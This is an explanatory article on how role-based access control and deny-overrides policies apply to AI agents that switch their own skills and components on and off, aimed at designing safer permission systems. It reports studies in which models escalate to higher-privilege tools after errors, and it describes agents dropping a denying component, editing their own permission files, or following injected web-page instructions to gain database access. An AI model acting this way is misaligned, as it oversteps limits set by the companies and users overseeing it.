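# Permission sets that an AI agent can change by activating its own roles

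## What is a role, and what does it mean for an agent to activate one?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading a file or sending a message, and ordinary software carries them out. Developers often build an agent from several parts: skills, which package instructions for a kind of task; modes, which change how the agent works; and subagents, which do part of a job for it. These parts can come with permissions and prohibitions. An agent that can switch its own parts on and off can therefore change what it may do during a job, without anyone editing its permissions.

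Computer security researchers have studied a similar arrangement for decades under the name role-based access control (RBAC). An administrator attaches permissions to roles, such as cashier or auditor, and assigns people to those roles. Each person then chooses which of their assigned roles to switch on while working. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) traces the concept to multi-user online systems of the 1970s. The standard definitions go back to *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001), where NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The American National Standards Institute approved a revised text in February 2004 as INCITS 359 (*Information Technology*, 2004). The current edition is *Information technology* (INCITS, 2012), reaffirmed in 2022. By 2010, most users in enterprises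 of 500 or more were using RBAC, according to an analysis cited in *Role Based Access Control*, an archived NIST project page.

### Permissions, roles and sessions

Ferraiolo and colleagues define a permission as an approval to perform an operation on one or more protected objects, such as reading a particular file or deleting rows from a database table. A role is a job function with some authority and responsibility attached, and it works as a named set of permissions. A user can have many roles, and many users can have the same role. A user's assigned roles are the ones the administrator has given them.

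A session is a period of work by one user with its own set of active roles. This active set, written A, must be a subset of the user's assigned roles. If P(r) stands for the permissions attached to role r, the permissions available in the session are the union over the active roles:

permissions(A) = ⋃ P(r), taken over every role r in A

If one active role permits reading and appending to a ledger, and another permits reading and deleting, the session permits all three operations. An assigned role that is inactive adds no permissions. A user may have several sessions open at once, each with a different set of active roles.

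Four functions run a session, and Ferraiolo and colleagues give exact conditions for each:

- **CreateSession** opens a session with a default set of active roles. The user must exist, and every role in the set must be among the user's assigned roles.
- **AddActiveRole** adds a role to the active set. The user, the role and the session must exist, the session must belong to the user, and the role must be assigned to the user and not already active.
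- **DropActiveRole** removes a role from the active set. The session must belong to the user, and the role must be active in it.
- **CheckAccess** answers yes or no when the session asks to perform an operation on an object. The answer is yes if and only if at least one active role has the permission.

AddActiveRole does not check the purpose of an activation, and no administrator has to approve it at the time, because the earlier role assignment already authorizes it. An optional part of the standard, dynamic separation of duty, can forbid certain roles from being active together. In the base model of Sandhu and colleagues, the choice of active roles is "entirely up to the user's discretion". Only a security officer can change who holds a role or what the role permits, while the user can change only A.

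Users can choose which of their roles to activate because of least privilege, the principle that a user should have no more permissions at any moment than the task requires. Someone with a powerful role can leave it off for ordinary work and activate it when needed, so that a mistake does less damage.

Li, Byun and Bertino, in *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control*, wanted to make sessions optional instead of part of the standard's core, because important products for managing access across a company don't have them. Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu (2007), in *RBAC Standard Rationale*, replied that without sessions all of a user's roles are active all the time, which can violate least privilege. The two groups also disagreed about how many roles a session should be able to hold. Li and colleagues argued that the standard should also allow systems with one active role per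 session. They pointed out that when a session can hold several roles, assigning a user one more role implicitly lets the user activate it together with every role they already have. A reviewer then has to examine combinations of roles, where excess power is harder to spot than in a single oversized role. Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu answered that allowing only one active role leads administrators to write large roles covering whole jobs, whereas a user with several small roles can activate just those that fit the current activity.

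Both sides have a point, but the concern about combinations matters more when an agent has many components. An agent that can freely switch ten components on and off has 1,024 possible active sets.

### Human users and positive permissions

Ferraiolo and colleagues define a user as a human being. They say the concept could extend to "machines, networks, or intelligent autonomous agents" but leave these out for simplicity. Sandhu and colleagues had made the same restriction in 1996, with robots among their examples of what it excluded, and ANSI kept it in 2004. The mathematics does not require users to be human, because users are just members of a set, and the union formula and the four functions work the same way if some of those members are programs. However, the argument for leaving activation to the user's discretion seems to assume someone who wants to limit the damage from their own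 mistakes.

The 2001 proposal also omits negative permissions, which are rules that forbid an action. In a footnote, Ferraiolo and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had discussed them and say that an implementation could add them. Sandhu and colleagues had been firmer, treating permissions as always positive and a denial of access as a constraint on the system. ANSI's text defines a permission as an approval and no longer has the footnote.

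Because of this omission, activating a role under the union formula never removes a permission, and dropping a role never adds one. CheckAccess has no conflicts to resolve, because one active role with the right permission is enough, whatever the other roles contain. An operation is off limits only when no active role permits it.

### Components, action surface and authority

*Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 agent systems and 51 academic papers to see how agents are put together. Besides the model's weights, it found reusable prompts and instruction files, retrieved documents and memory, callable tools, workflows, plugins, interfaces to outside services, and skills. A skill is first available, when the host (the software that runs the agent) can find it. It is then selectable, when the host offers it for selection, usually through a short description,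 and finally active, when its instructions or other effects enter the run. A user can request the activation, a rule can trigger it (for example, when a keyword appears in the prompt), or the model can propose a skill from the descriptions, in which case the system decides whether to permit it. Subagents follow the same pattern. In the formal model in *When Child Inherits* (2026), an agent with the right capability can create a subagent with its own role and capabilities, and the role determines which resources the subagent can reach.

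A part of this kind acts as a role when the host attaches permissions or denials to it, and "component" here means a part that carries either. *SkillGuard* (2026), a proposed permission system for skills, comes close to the RBAC functions. When the agent loads a skill, SkillGuard registers the skill's permissions, much as AddActiveRole would. Before each tool call, it maps the request to a capability and checks that capability against the session's permission list, as CheckAccess would. The user decides whether to allow the call if the skill has not declared the capability, if the declared limits do not match the request, or if the permission is a dangerous one. Components can also carry restrictions. Xia and colleagues describe a setting in Claude Code, a coding agent, that lets a skill remove tools for the turn that invokes it.

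Many skills are much less like roles than this. The common specification for skills has an optional allowed-tools field, but *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) explains that this field lists pre-approved tools and need not cover everything the skill can do. Such a skill can reach whatever the agent could already reach. That may be a lot, since half of the skill listings in the study showed evidence that they could run shell commands. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends permissions more like those of phone apps, with skills declaring in advance what they need, and describes fine-grained permission control as still uncommon in practice.

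In this field, the word "role" can also refer to a role prompt, in which developers often tell a model that it is a researcher or a code reviewer, and the two meanings can be confused. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that a role prompt may steer behaviour but does not by itself establish an enforced boundary. A role in the RBAC sense exists only where the system checks it before acting.

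That consultation happens at the authorization boundary, which lies between a model's request for a tool call and the execution of that request. In the path laid out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the host shows the model a set of tool definitions, the model emits a structured request, and the host executes it and returns the result, which may influence what the model does next. The agent's action surface, on the model's side of the boundary, is the set of tools and operations that the agent can see and ask for. Its authority, on the other side, is the set of operations that the system will carry out when the agent asks.

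An agent's action surface can be larger or smaller than its authority. A research agent may be able to compose a valid request to a stockbroker, but the request fails if the agent's authority excludes placing orders. It is more dangerous when the authority is larger than the action surface. When Xia and colleagues checked two agent systems against their recommended architecture, they found a route through the shell that the rules on the file tools did not cover. Removing a file tool from the model's view shrinks the action surface, but if a shell command can still change the same file, the agent's authority is as large as before.

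Activation can also affect the surface and the authority at different times. In an example that Xia and colleagues take from Claude Code's documentation, a skill for committing code pre-approves three git commands. The pre-approval covers only the turn that invokes the skill, but the skill's instructions can stay in the model's context afterwards. In terms of authority, a component is active as long as its permissions or denials are in force, whether or not its text is still in the context.

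### A running example

Suppose a company gives an agent four components, and the agent can activate and drop any of them at will, as a user can with AddActiveRole and DropActiveRole.

| Component | Allows | Denies |
|---|---|---|
| R (research) | file.read, web.send | nothing |
| D (development) | file.read, file.write | nothing |
| L (release) | deploy | nothing |
| C (customer data) | db.read | web.send |

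web.send sends data to an outside address, deploy releases a new version of the company's software, and db.read reads the customer database. The file operations do what their names suggest. C includes a denial along with its permission so that the agent cannot send anything out while it can read customer records.

Because the standard has no negative permissions, the union formula needs an addition. Let P(c) be the permissions of component c and D(c) its denials. The effective permissions under an active set A are all the permissions of the active components minus all their denials:

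E(A) = ⋃ P(c) \ ⋃ D(c), with both unions taken over every component c in A

One denial thus outweighs any number of permissions, a rule that security engineers call deny-overrides. If no active component has a denial, E(A) is the same as the union in the 2001 proposal. For three of the possible active sets it works out as follows:

- E({R}) = {file.read, web.send}
- E({C}) = {db.read} \ {web.send} = {db.read}
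- E({R, C}) = {file.read, web.send, db.read} \ {web.send} = {file.read, db.read}

C's denial of web.send has an effect only when another active component, such as R, permits web.send. An agent that starts with R and activates C gains db.read and loses web.send in one step, which cannot happen under the original formula. If the agent then drops C, it loses db.read and regains web.send.

The human users in the 2001 proposal chose how many of their existing permissions to switch on. The agent also chooses which prohibitions apply to it. For example, the company's ban on sending data out applies while C is active, and the agent decides whether C is active. The agent makes these choices in the middle of a task, and its model's next step may depend on the result of its last tool call, so a web page or document it has just read can influence which components it activates.

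## When does activating a role amount to privilege escalation?

Privilege escalation means gaining permissions beyond those one is supposed to have. On a Linux machine, for example, an ordinary user might exploit a bug to reach another user's files, or to take over root, the administrator account. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, call the first horizontal escalation and the second vertical escalation. An agent that activates one of its own roles also gains permissions, but it exploits no bug, and someone assigned it the role on purpose. Whether the activation is an escalation depends on which limit it crosses.

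### Three boundaries

Activating a role can give an agent permissions beyond its current active set, its assigned roles, or what its present task warrants. In the running example, the agent might have only the research component R active when its user asks it to correct a spelling mistake in a file.

- The agent activates D (development) and gains file.write. This takes it past its active set only, because D is among its assigned components and the task calls for changing a file.
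- The agent activates L (release) and gains deploy. L is also among its assigned components, but nobody needs to release software to correct a spelling mistake. The agent has gone past its active set and past its task.
- The agent activates a payments component that the company assigned only to the finance department's agent. This crosses all three boundaries.

Activating a role that the user has not been assigned is privilege escalation in the traditional sense. AddActiveRole rejects such a role, so this can happen only if the check is faulty or someone changes the assignments.

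Gaining permissions beyond the active set is normal use if no other limit is exceeded. Ferraiolo and colleagues expect users to add and drop roles during a session. If every addition counted as an escalation, users would have to activate every role at the start to avoid escalating, and sessions would have no purpose.

The task is harder to account for because RBAC doesn't represent it. CheckAccess takes a session, an operation and an object, none of which describes what the user is trying to do. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledged that RBAC supports least privilege but cannot enforce it.

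Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action outside the minimal set needed to fulfil the user's request, so an agent can escalate without leaving its assigned roles. If the agent activates components through a tool call, an unnecessary activation arguably counts as escalation even when the agent never uses the new permission. The definition's weak point is the minimal set. An oracle supplies it in the formal model, but Ji and colleagues concede that defenders often do not know it in advance.

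The minimal set also changes from one request to the next, so the same skill can be appropriate for one task and excessive for another. *SkillScope* (2026) calls this task-conditioned over-privilege. Developers also cannot safely let the agent choose the set. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a benchmark, AuthBench, in which coding agents often left out permissions they needed and included unnecessary ones.

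How an activation starts gives the host some evidence of whether the user wants it. Xia and colleagues describe how users of Codex, a coding agent, can pick a skill by name or from a menu. Doing so shows that the user wants that skill. When the agent proposes a skill itself, the host's only evidence is the model's interpretation of the task.

### When the chooser is a program reading untrusted text

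Sandhu (1998), in *Role Activation Hierarchies*, compares RBAC with lattice-based access control, which puts security labels on data and programs and restricts the direction in which information can flow. Sandhu writes that concerns about users' authority largely drove RBAC, while lattice models focus much more on Trojan horses, which are programs that do something hidden with the permissions of whoever runs them. An agent following instructions from a malicious document resembles a Trojan horse because an outsider influences how it uses permissions that are legitimately available to it.

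Suppose the agent is researching a supplier with R active, and a page on the supplier's website contains an instruction to load the customer data component and confirm an account number. The agent activates C and gains db.read. Under RBAC this is normal use, because C is among its assigned components. But the research did not require the customer database, and whoever wrote the page caused the agent to gain access to a database they cannot access themselves. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, lists among the risks of skills that instructions in a web page or user document can lead an agent to misuse a benign but privileged skill.

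In security, a confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines this formally, using a relation that lists which subjects can access which resources. A confused deputy occurs when the relation includes (agent, resource) but not (user, resource), and the agent accesses the resource at the user's request. For example, an employee who cannot open the personnel database might ask an agent that can for everyone's salary. Self-activation adds a step. When the agent read the supplier's page, it could not yet read the customer database, and it acquired that access in response to the page's text.

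Ji and colleagues tested a similar attack on an agent that controlled a smart home. The agent's model was defended by SecAlign, which fine-tunes models to resist injected instructions. To the owner's request to read messages left by guests, the researchers appended an attacker's instruction to open the front door. They report that the attack remained highly feasible. The agent already had access to the door tool, so only the task boundary separated the two requests.

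Their threat model assumes that agents do not escalate unless adversarial input prompts them to. Later experiments make that assumption hard to maintain. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks. Each task had three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, and any of the six could complete it. Lower-privilege tools could fail with a temporary error. They counted a run as over-privileged if the model used a higher-privilege tool before trying all the lower-privilege ones. Six of the models did this in more than 30% of tasks, though Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in only 5 tasks, but switched to one after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35.

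In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on eight models in October 2026 and found escalation rates from 1.5% to 63.4%. Two small Qwen models had the highest rates, 56.6% and 63.4%. When no tool failed, these two used a higher-privilege tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of tasks, so most of their escalation was a reaction to errors. Labelling each tool with its privilege level lowered the rates, but on most models it mainly delayed escalation. The models tried each lower-privilege tool once and then moved up, even though a second attempt would have worked.

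In these experiments, models chose between tools that were all available from the start, without having to activate a component first. Still, a model that turns to a stronger tool after a temporary error might well activate a stronger component for the same reason. An ordinary error message could then cause an escalation without any attacker.

### Which moves widen the effective permissions

An agent can change its active set in four basic ways. It can activate or drop a component that permits something, or activate or drop one that denies something. To keep the cases separate, suppose the company adds an offline mode, X, which allows nothing and denies web.send.

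| Move | Example | Effect on E(A) | Can it widen E(A)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a component that permits | Activate D while R is active | Adds file.write | Yes, unless the operation is already available or an active component denies it |
| Drop a component that permits | Drop D while R stays active | Removes file.write | No |
| Activate a component that denies | Activate X while R is active | Removes web.send | No |
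| Drop a component that denies | Drop X while R stays active | Restores web.send | Yes, if a remaining component permits the operation and none denies it |

The exact conditions follow from the definition of E(A). Let P(A) be everything that the active components permit and D(A) everything that they deny, so that E(A) = P(A) \ D(A). Activating a component c then adds these operations:

P(c) \ (P(A) ∪ D(A) ∪ D(c))

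If B is the active set that remains after the agent drops c, dropping it adds these:

E(B) ∩ D(c)

The second expression is empty whenever c has no denials, so a system built on the original RBAC model can control any widening of permissions through AddActiveRole alone. If components can carry denials, the system also needs to control DropActiveRole, which in the 2001 proposal does not check what the user will be able to do afterwards.

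C permits some operations and denies others, so activating or dropping it combines the effects in two rows of the table. Neither E({R}) nor E({R, C}) contains the other, so neither state is more privileged overall. To detect widening, a host has to compare the two sets operation by operation.

### Editing a component is administration

The agent could also edit one of the components without changing its active set. If it adds deploy to R's permissions while R is active, E({R}) grows from {file.read, web.send} to {file.read, web.send, deploy}, although A is still {R}. It could also delete web.send from the denials in C.

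Activating a role selects from permissions and denials that someone else has fixed, whereas editing a component changes those permissions and denials. An edit affects every active set that contains the component, including those of other agents. It can also add an operation that none of the agent's assigned components allowed before, so an agent can exceed the limits of its original assignment without activating anything.

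RBAC separates activating a role from changing what a role permits or who holds it. Ferraiolo and colleagues list AddActiveRole and DropActiveRole among the system functions that support a session. GrantPermission, which adds a permission to a role, and AssignUser, which gives a role to a user, are administrative commands. In the model of Sandhu and colleagues, ordinary permissions cover data and resources but never roles and assignments. Changing those requires administrative permissions, which only administrative roles can hold. They give the example of mainframes where an operator could access all resources but not change permissions, and a security officer could change permissions but not access resources.

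The separation is easy to lose in an agent, because its components are often text files. If the host reads a component's permissions from a file that the agent can write to, file.write is in effect an administrative permission. An agent with D active could then rewrite R, C or even D. Xia and colleagues recommend keeping a skill's guidance separate from the host's decisions about permissions. The host can take a skill's declared needs into account, but it decides what the agent may do by its own rules. Editing the skill then doesn't change the agent's authority, as long as the agent can't also edit the host's rules.

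Giving permissions to another agent is also administration. In *L3M* (2026), a design for agents that extend themselves, an agent can issue grants to its child agents but never to itself. Such a rule needs a limit on what the parent can grant. Otherwise the parent could give a child permissions that the parent lacks and direct the child to use them.

### One active role or several

The permissions an agent can gain by activation alone depend partly on how many roles it can have active at once. Li, Byun and Bertino based much of their case for allowing only one active role on the principle of fail-safe defaults, which says that a system should refuse access unless someone has explicitly permitted it. In their example, an employee is both a developer and a quality tester but should not have both sets of permissions in one session. If several roles can be active, the employee can combine the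 two sets until an administrator forbids it, so an oversight by the administrator results in excess access. If only one can be active, the employee gets both sets together only when an administrator deliberately creates a combined role, and an oversight causes inconvenience instead.

Besides objecting that administrators would write oversized roles, Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu raised practical objections in *RBAC Standard Rationale*. Users might have to log on and off many times a day, and some might end up with several accounts, which makes it harder to separate duties and hold people accountable. The 2001 proposal was less certain, suggesting that activating several roles seemed appropriate in systems with hundreds or thousands of roles, but perhaps not in those with tens.

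If an agent has 40 small skills, each permitting one or two operations, and several can be active together, the developer has 780 pairs to review, plus larger combinations. A developer who forbids the dangerous combinations one by one is likely to miss some. If only one skill can be active at a time, the developer reviews the 40 skills and any combined skills someone has written. The argument from fail-safe defaults therefore gets stronger as the number of skills grows, even though writing combined skills also becomes more work.

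One of the practical objections is much weaker for an agent than for an employee, because an agent need not log on again to switch skills and can do so between two tool calls. It could read a file with one skill and write the result with another, since each call needs only its own permission. But this ease of switching also limits the protection, because what the agent read under C can remain in the model's context after it switches to R. The single-role rule therefore separates the operations but not the information. C's denial of web.send also has no effect under this rule, because C does not permit web.send and no other component can be active alongside it.

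The objection about oversized roles holds up better. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to single-role activation, without any attack. For each email, e-commerce or file management request, ten models each had to pick one skill from a library of 20, using short descriptions. The skills had five levels of privilege, which the models could not see, and broader skills could often do the work of narrower ones. The models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of the 600 requests, mostly by choosing a more privileged skill than necessary. Failure rates were only 3.3% to 16.7% when a request made the required authority nearly explicit, but 75.3% to 87.3% when the wording suggested a broader scope than the request required. If developers offer large combined skills next to small ones, agents will probably choose the large ones too often.

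The models in that test had no instruction to prefer the least privilege. In the experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, such an instruction reduced over-privileged choices by Qwen3.5-397B from 38.4% to 9.9%.

Activating several small roles also requires good judgment from whoever activates them. Mühlbacher and Praher, who proposed an extension to RBAC sessions, thought users would very likely activate more roles than their work required. Agents with small skills may also use more tools than they need. In a second part of the FORTIS test, the models received a skill's full document, including its limits, and selected tools for a request. They chose tools beyond the minimum in 43.8% to 61.2% of cases. The host therefore needs to enforce a skill's stated limits, however small the skill is.

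If an agent can activate only one role at a time, a bad choice of role gives it the permissions of a single component, which someone wrote and could have reviewed. With several roles active, it may have any combination of permissions that nobody thought to forbid. One role at a time is therefore the safer default for an agent, provided that developers keep broad combined skills rare.

Another option is to divide the work between agents. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a procedure that groups related processes into roles and checks that no role touches data its processes do not need. If one does, the designer divides the work more finely. Separate agents or people then fill the roles, which limits the damage from a faulty step by any one of them. This keeps roles small without requiring any agent to combine them. But someone has to decide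 which permissions each agent gets, and models are unreliable at that too. *From Procedures to Permissions* reports that models coordinating subagents in the ClawArena-Team benchmark tended to give them too many permissions for the shared workspace.

### Inheriting permissions and being entitled to activate a role

Even a single active role can carry many permissions if it inherits them from other roles. Many RBAC systems arrange roles in a hierarchy in which a senior role, such as specialist physician, includes the permissions of a junior one, such as physician. Sandhu pointed out that these hierarchies have two effects. A user who activates the senior role inherits the permissions of its junior roles. A member of the senior role can also activate a junior role without activating the senior one.

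Almost all earlier models that let users activate roles used one hierarchy to determine both which permissions a role inherits and which roles a user may activate. This caused problems when two roles had to be kept separate. In Sandhu's example, a shop manager can correct a cashier's errors and can also work as a cashier, but must not do both at once. The manager should be allowed to activate the Cashier role without a separate assignment. But if the Manager role inherited Cashier's permissions, activating Manager would combine the powers that the shop wants to separate.

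Sandhu's solution uses two relations. Write r ≥ s if role r inherits the permissions of role s, and r ⪰ s if members of r are entitled to activate s. Every pair related by ≥ must also be related by ⪰, but not the other way round. Two rules then govern a session:

- A user can activate role s if the user has an assigned role r with r ⪰ s.
- An active role r supplies the permissions of every role s with r ≥ s, including its own.

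In the shop, Manager ⪰ Cashier holds but Manager ≥ Cashier does not. Sandhu's definition of a user explicitly includes autonomous agents, so the model applies to them without extension.

Suppose the company gives its agent a maintainer role, M, which is senior to R, D and L and has no permissions of its own. If M inherits from all three, activating M gives the agent file.read, web.send, file.write and deploy in one step. The agent's active set then contains only M, so a limit of one active role doesn't prevent this. If M only entitles the agent to activate the junior roles, the agent must activate each one separately to get its permissions, and the host can check or record each activation. A limit of one active role would then prevent the agent from having file.write and deploy at the same time.

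Inheritance can also defeat a rule against activating two particular roles together. Li, Byun and Bertino describe a case in which r1 inherits from r2, r3 inherits from r4, and a rule forbids activating r2 and r4 in the same session. A user who activates r1 and r3 has the permissions of both forbidden roles without activating either, so checking only the list of active roles does not detect the conflict. They suggest that activating a role should also activate the roles it inherits from. Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu's reply rejected this analysis of inheritance as incomplete and partly mistaken, but did not specifically address this case.

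Sandhu's model has only positive permissions, so it does not cover how denials are inherited. If M is also senior to C, the designer has to decide whether M inherits C's denial as well as its permission. If it does, M loses web.send. If M inherits only the permission, it can read the customer database and send data out, which C's denial was meant to prevent. With only an activation hierarchy, C's permission and denial both take effect when the agent activates C.

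Some designs for current agents combine inheritance with a ceiling, an upper limit on permissions that the agent cannot raise. In *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), custom roles can inherit from existing ones and add permissions, but a maximum permission set applies regardless of inheritance. If the ceiling excluded deploy, the agent could not perform that operation even if it activated M. But if the company included both db.read and web.send in the ceiling because the agent needs each at different times, the ceiling would not stop the agent from having them together.

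## Why can an agent escape a denial by switching off the role that carries it?

In the running example, an agent with R (research) and C (customer data) active cannot use web.send because C denies it. If the agent drops C, it can use web.send again through R. Deny-overrides combines only the decisions of active components, so switching a component off removes its denial.

### How deny-overrides reaches a decision

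The best-known definition of deny-overrides belongs to XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language), a language for access policies from the standards body OASIS. In an XACML system, an enforcement point guards a resource and asks a decision point whether to allow each request. The decision point evaluates the policies and returns one of four outcomes:

- **Permit:** the policies allow the request.
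- **Deny:** the policies forbid it.
- **Not applicable:** no policy covers it.
- **Indeterminate:** the decision point could not decide, for example because of an error or missing information.

Each rule has a condition and an effect, which is either "permit" or "deny". A rule that denies access to contractors returns "deny" if the requester is a contractor and "not applicable" otherwise. If the decision point cannot evaluate the condition, the rule returns "indeterminate" with a label showing whether it might otherwise have returned "deny" or "permit". For a policy with several rules, the label can also show that either result was possible.

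OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026) sets out deny-overrides in seven steps. The decision point stops at the first step that fits:

1. If any result is deny, the outcome is deny.
2. If any result is indeterminate (either), the outcome is indeterminate (either).
3. If one result is indeterminate (deny) and another is permit or indeterminate (permit), the outcome is indeterminate (either).
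4. If any result is indeterminate (deny), the outcome is indeterminate (deny).
5. If any result is permit, the outcome is permit.
6. If any result is indeterminate (permit), the outcome is indeterminate (permit).
7. If none of these holds, the outcome is not applicable.

A permit therefore prevails only if no result is a deny or might have been one. Because of steps 2 and 3, a prohibition that the decision point fails to evaluate still blocks the permit, but a prohibition that is not applicable has no effect.

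ACAL, a draft successor to XACML 3.0 dated 18 February 2026, takes over XACML's general model, including the combining algorithms, and lets implementers write policies in JSON, YAML or XML. A companion draft of the same date, OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026), keeps the XACML name but now covers only the XML format. Both are first committee drafts and may still change. One section of the ACAL draft is marked as needing a major rewrite, but it covers extensions, not combining algorithms.

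### One request under five combining rules

The ACAL draft defines several other ways to combine results. Under permit-overrides, one permit outweighs any number of denials. First-applicable goes through the results in order and returns the first one other than "not applicable". Deny-unless-permit returns permit if any result is permit, and deny otherwise. Permit-unless-deny returns deny if any result is deny, and permit otherwise.

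Suppose the agent requests web.send and the host treats each active component as a policy. R returns permit, C returns deny, and the development component D returns not applicable because it has no rule about sending.

| Combining rule | {R, C} | {R} | {C} | {D} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Permit | Deny | Not applicable |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit | Deny | Not applicable |
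| First-applicable, R listed first | Permit | Permit | Deny | Not applicable |
| First-applicable, C listed first | Deny | Permit | Deny | Not applicable |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit | Deny | Deny |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit | Deny | Permit |

Deny-unless-permit lets R's permission override C's denial, even though its name sounds strict. Its advantage is that it always gives a definite answer. First-applicable depends on the order of the list. If the host listed components in order of activation, the agent could keep web.send by activating R before C. Permit-unless-deny would be a poor choice for an agent that controls its own components, because it permits everything when no components are active.

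All of these rules permit web.send under {R}. R's permit is the only result to combine there, so a stricter combining rule would not help. A rule that turned a lone permit into a denial would make R's permission useless.

The effective permissions E(A) correspond to deny-overrides with an enforcement point that allows an operation only if the outcome is permit. Some systems are less strict. OASIS notes that many web servers treat "not applicable" as a permit, and recommends adding a policy that denies whatever the other policies do not cover. This policy would have to be applied outside deny-overrides, or its denial would override every permit.

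### What deny-overrides protects against

Deny-overrides protects against adding a permissive component. Suppose the agent downloads a skill that permits every operation. As long as C is active, the agent still cannot use web.send, because C's denial overrides the new permission. In symbols, if an operation is in D(A), it is not in E(A ∪ {c}) for any component c.

This is useful when several people write policies independently. In an example from the ACAL draft, the owner of some personal information sets part of the policy on disclosing it, and the company that holds the information sets another part. Someone who writes a denial doesn't need to know what the others have permitted. Similarly, the author of C can forbid web.send without reading every skill the agent might install.

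The protection is absent whenever C is inactive, whether the agent has just dropped C or never activated it.

Dropping C does no harm if the company only wants to prevent the agent from reading the customer database and sending data at the same moment, because the agent loses db.read as it regains web.send. But if the company wants to keep customer data from leaving, the denial fails, because the agent may still have records in its context when it drops C and can then send them. Sequences like this are a problem for separation of duty in general.

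The offline mode X from the previous section fails more obviously. X denies web.send and permits nothing, so the agent loses no permissions by switching it off. If a company switches X on to keep an agent offline but lets the agent switch it off, the agent can choose whether to stay offline.

### Gaining access by withholding information

Researchers found the same weakness in attribute-based access control, which bases decisions on attributes of the requester (such as employer, nationality or role), the resource and the circumstances. These systems often collect attributes from several sources, and the requester may control some of them.

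Tschantz and Krishnamurthi addressed this problem in 2006 under the name "safety". Griesmayer and Morisset explain in *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (2013) that a policy is safe if an incomplete request gets access only when the complete request would too. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi showed that XACML 2.0 does not guarantee safety.

Crampton and Morisset (2011), in *PTaCL*, called the corresponding attack attribute hiding. In their example, company A lets its employees see a confidential resource unless they also work for company B, its direct competitor. Four requests show how the policy behaves:

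- Someone who works for A asks for the confidential resource and gets access.
- Someone who works for both A and B asks for it and does not.
- The person with two employers asks again but conceals the job at B. The request now looks like the first one and succeeds.
- Someone conceals every employer. The policy should not allow this request, because it contains no evidence that the person works for A.

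The third request is a partial attribute hiding attack, in which the requester withholds some values of an attribute and supplies others.

Crampton and Morisset also give a small policy that has this flaw because of deny-overrides. It denies any request in which attribute n has the value v and permits all others. It therefore denies a request with the values v and v′ but permits one with only v′. If n lists the agent's active components, with C as v and R as v′, these requests are {R, C} and {R}.

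A person who conceals a second employer still works there, so the company could correct its decision by getting employment records from a source it trusts. More accurate information would not help when an agent drops C, because the host's information about which components are active is already correct. The agent has changed the facts the decision depends on rather than concealed them.

Requiring an attribute to be present helps only in some cases. OASIS gives the example of a policy that permits access unless the requester is a credit risk. By default, a missing attribute counts as an empty list of values, so the denying rule finds no match and returns not applicable, and the requester gets a permit. If the policy author sets MustBePresent to true for that attribute and it is missing, the denying rule returns indeterminate (deny), and step 3 of deny-overrides prevents the permit.

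This setting would catch a request that listed no active components. But after the agent drops C, the list still contains R, so the attribute is present, and the rule about C doesn't match and has no effect. Crampton and Morisset likewise distinguish, in their language, a missing attribute from one that is present without the value in question. Partial hiding produces the second case, which they describe as hard to detect and prevent.

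### Resistance

Griesmayer and Morisset gave the desired property the name resistance. A request q is a set of attributes with their values, and q′ ⊆ q is the same request with some of them removed. A policy p is resistant if, for all such pairs:

if p(q′) = {permit}, then p(q) = {permit}

The braces are there because a policy can have several possible outcomes when information is missing. The definition also means that if the full request does not get a permit, no version of it with less information gets one either.

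Griesmayer and Morisset give the example of an organisation sponsored by Austria and France. To avoid conflicts of interest, nobody may review a document submitted by someone of the same nationality. Griesmayer and Morisset compare two policies for a document submitted by an Austrian. The first denies access to Austrians and permits everyone else, while the second permits access to French nationals and denies everyone else.

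| Nationalities in the request | Deny Austrians, permit others | Permit French, deny others |
|---|---|---|
| French | Permit | Permit |
| Austrian | Deny | Deny |
| French and Austrian | Deny | Permit |
| None given | Permit or deny | Permit or deny |

The first policy is not resistant, because a person with both nationalities is denied but can get a permit by leaving out the Austrian one. The second policy is resistant, because French nationality is enough for a permit whether or not the person has another nationality.

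However, the second policy also lets a person who is both French and Austrian review an Austrian's document, which the conflict-of-interest rule forbids. It is resistant because it permits this case, where the first policy was vulnerable. Any policy that permits a French national but denies someone who is both French and Austrian fails the definition of resistance, whatever language it is written in. A resistant policy can therefore be incorrect, and some reasonable policies cannot be resistant.

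For an agent's components, resistance means that if B ⊆ A, then E(B) ⊆ E(A). The original union formula for RBAC has this property because dropping a role can only remove permissions. The running example lacks it because {R} ⊆ {R, C}, but web.send is in E({R}) and not in E({R, C}).

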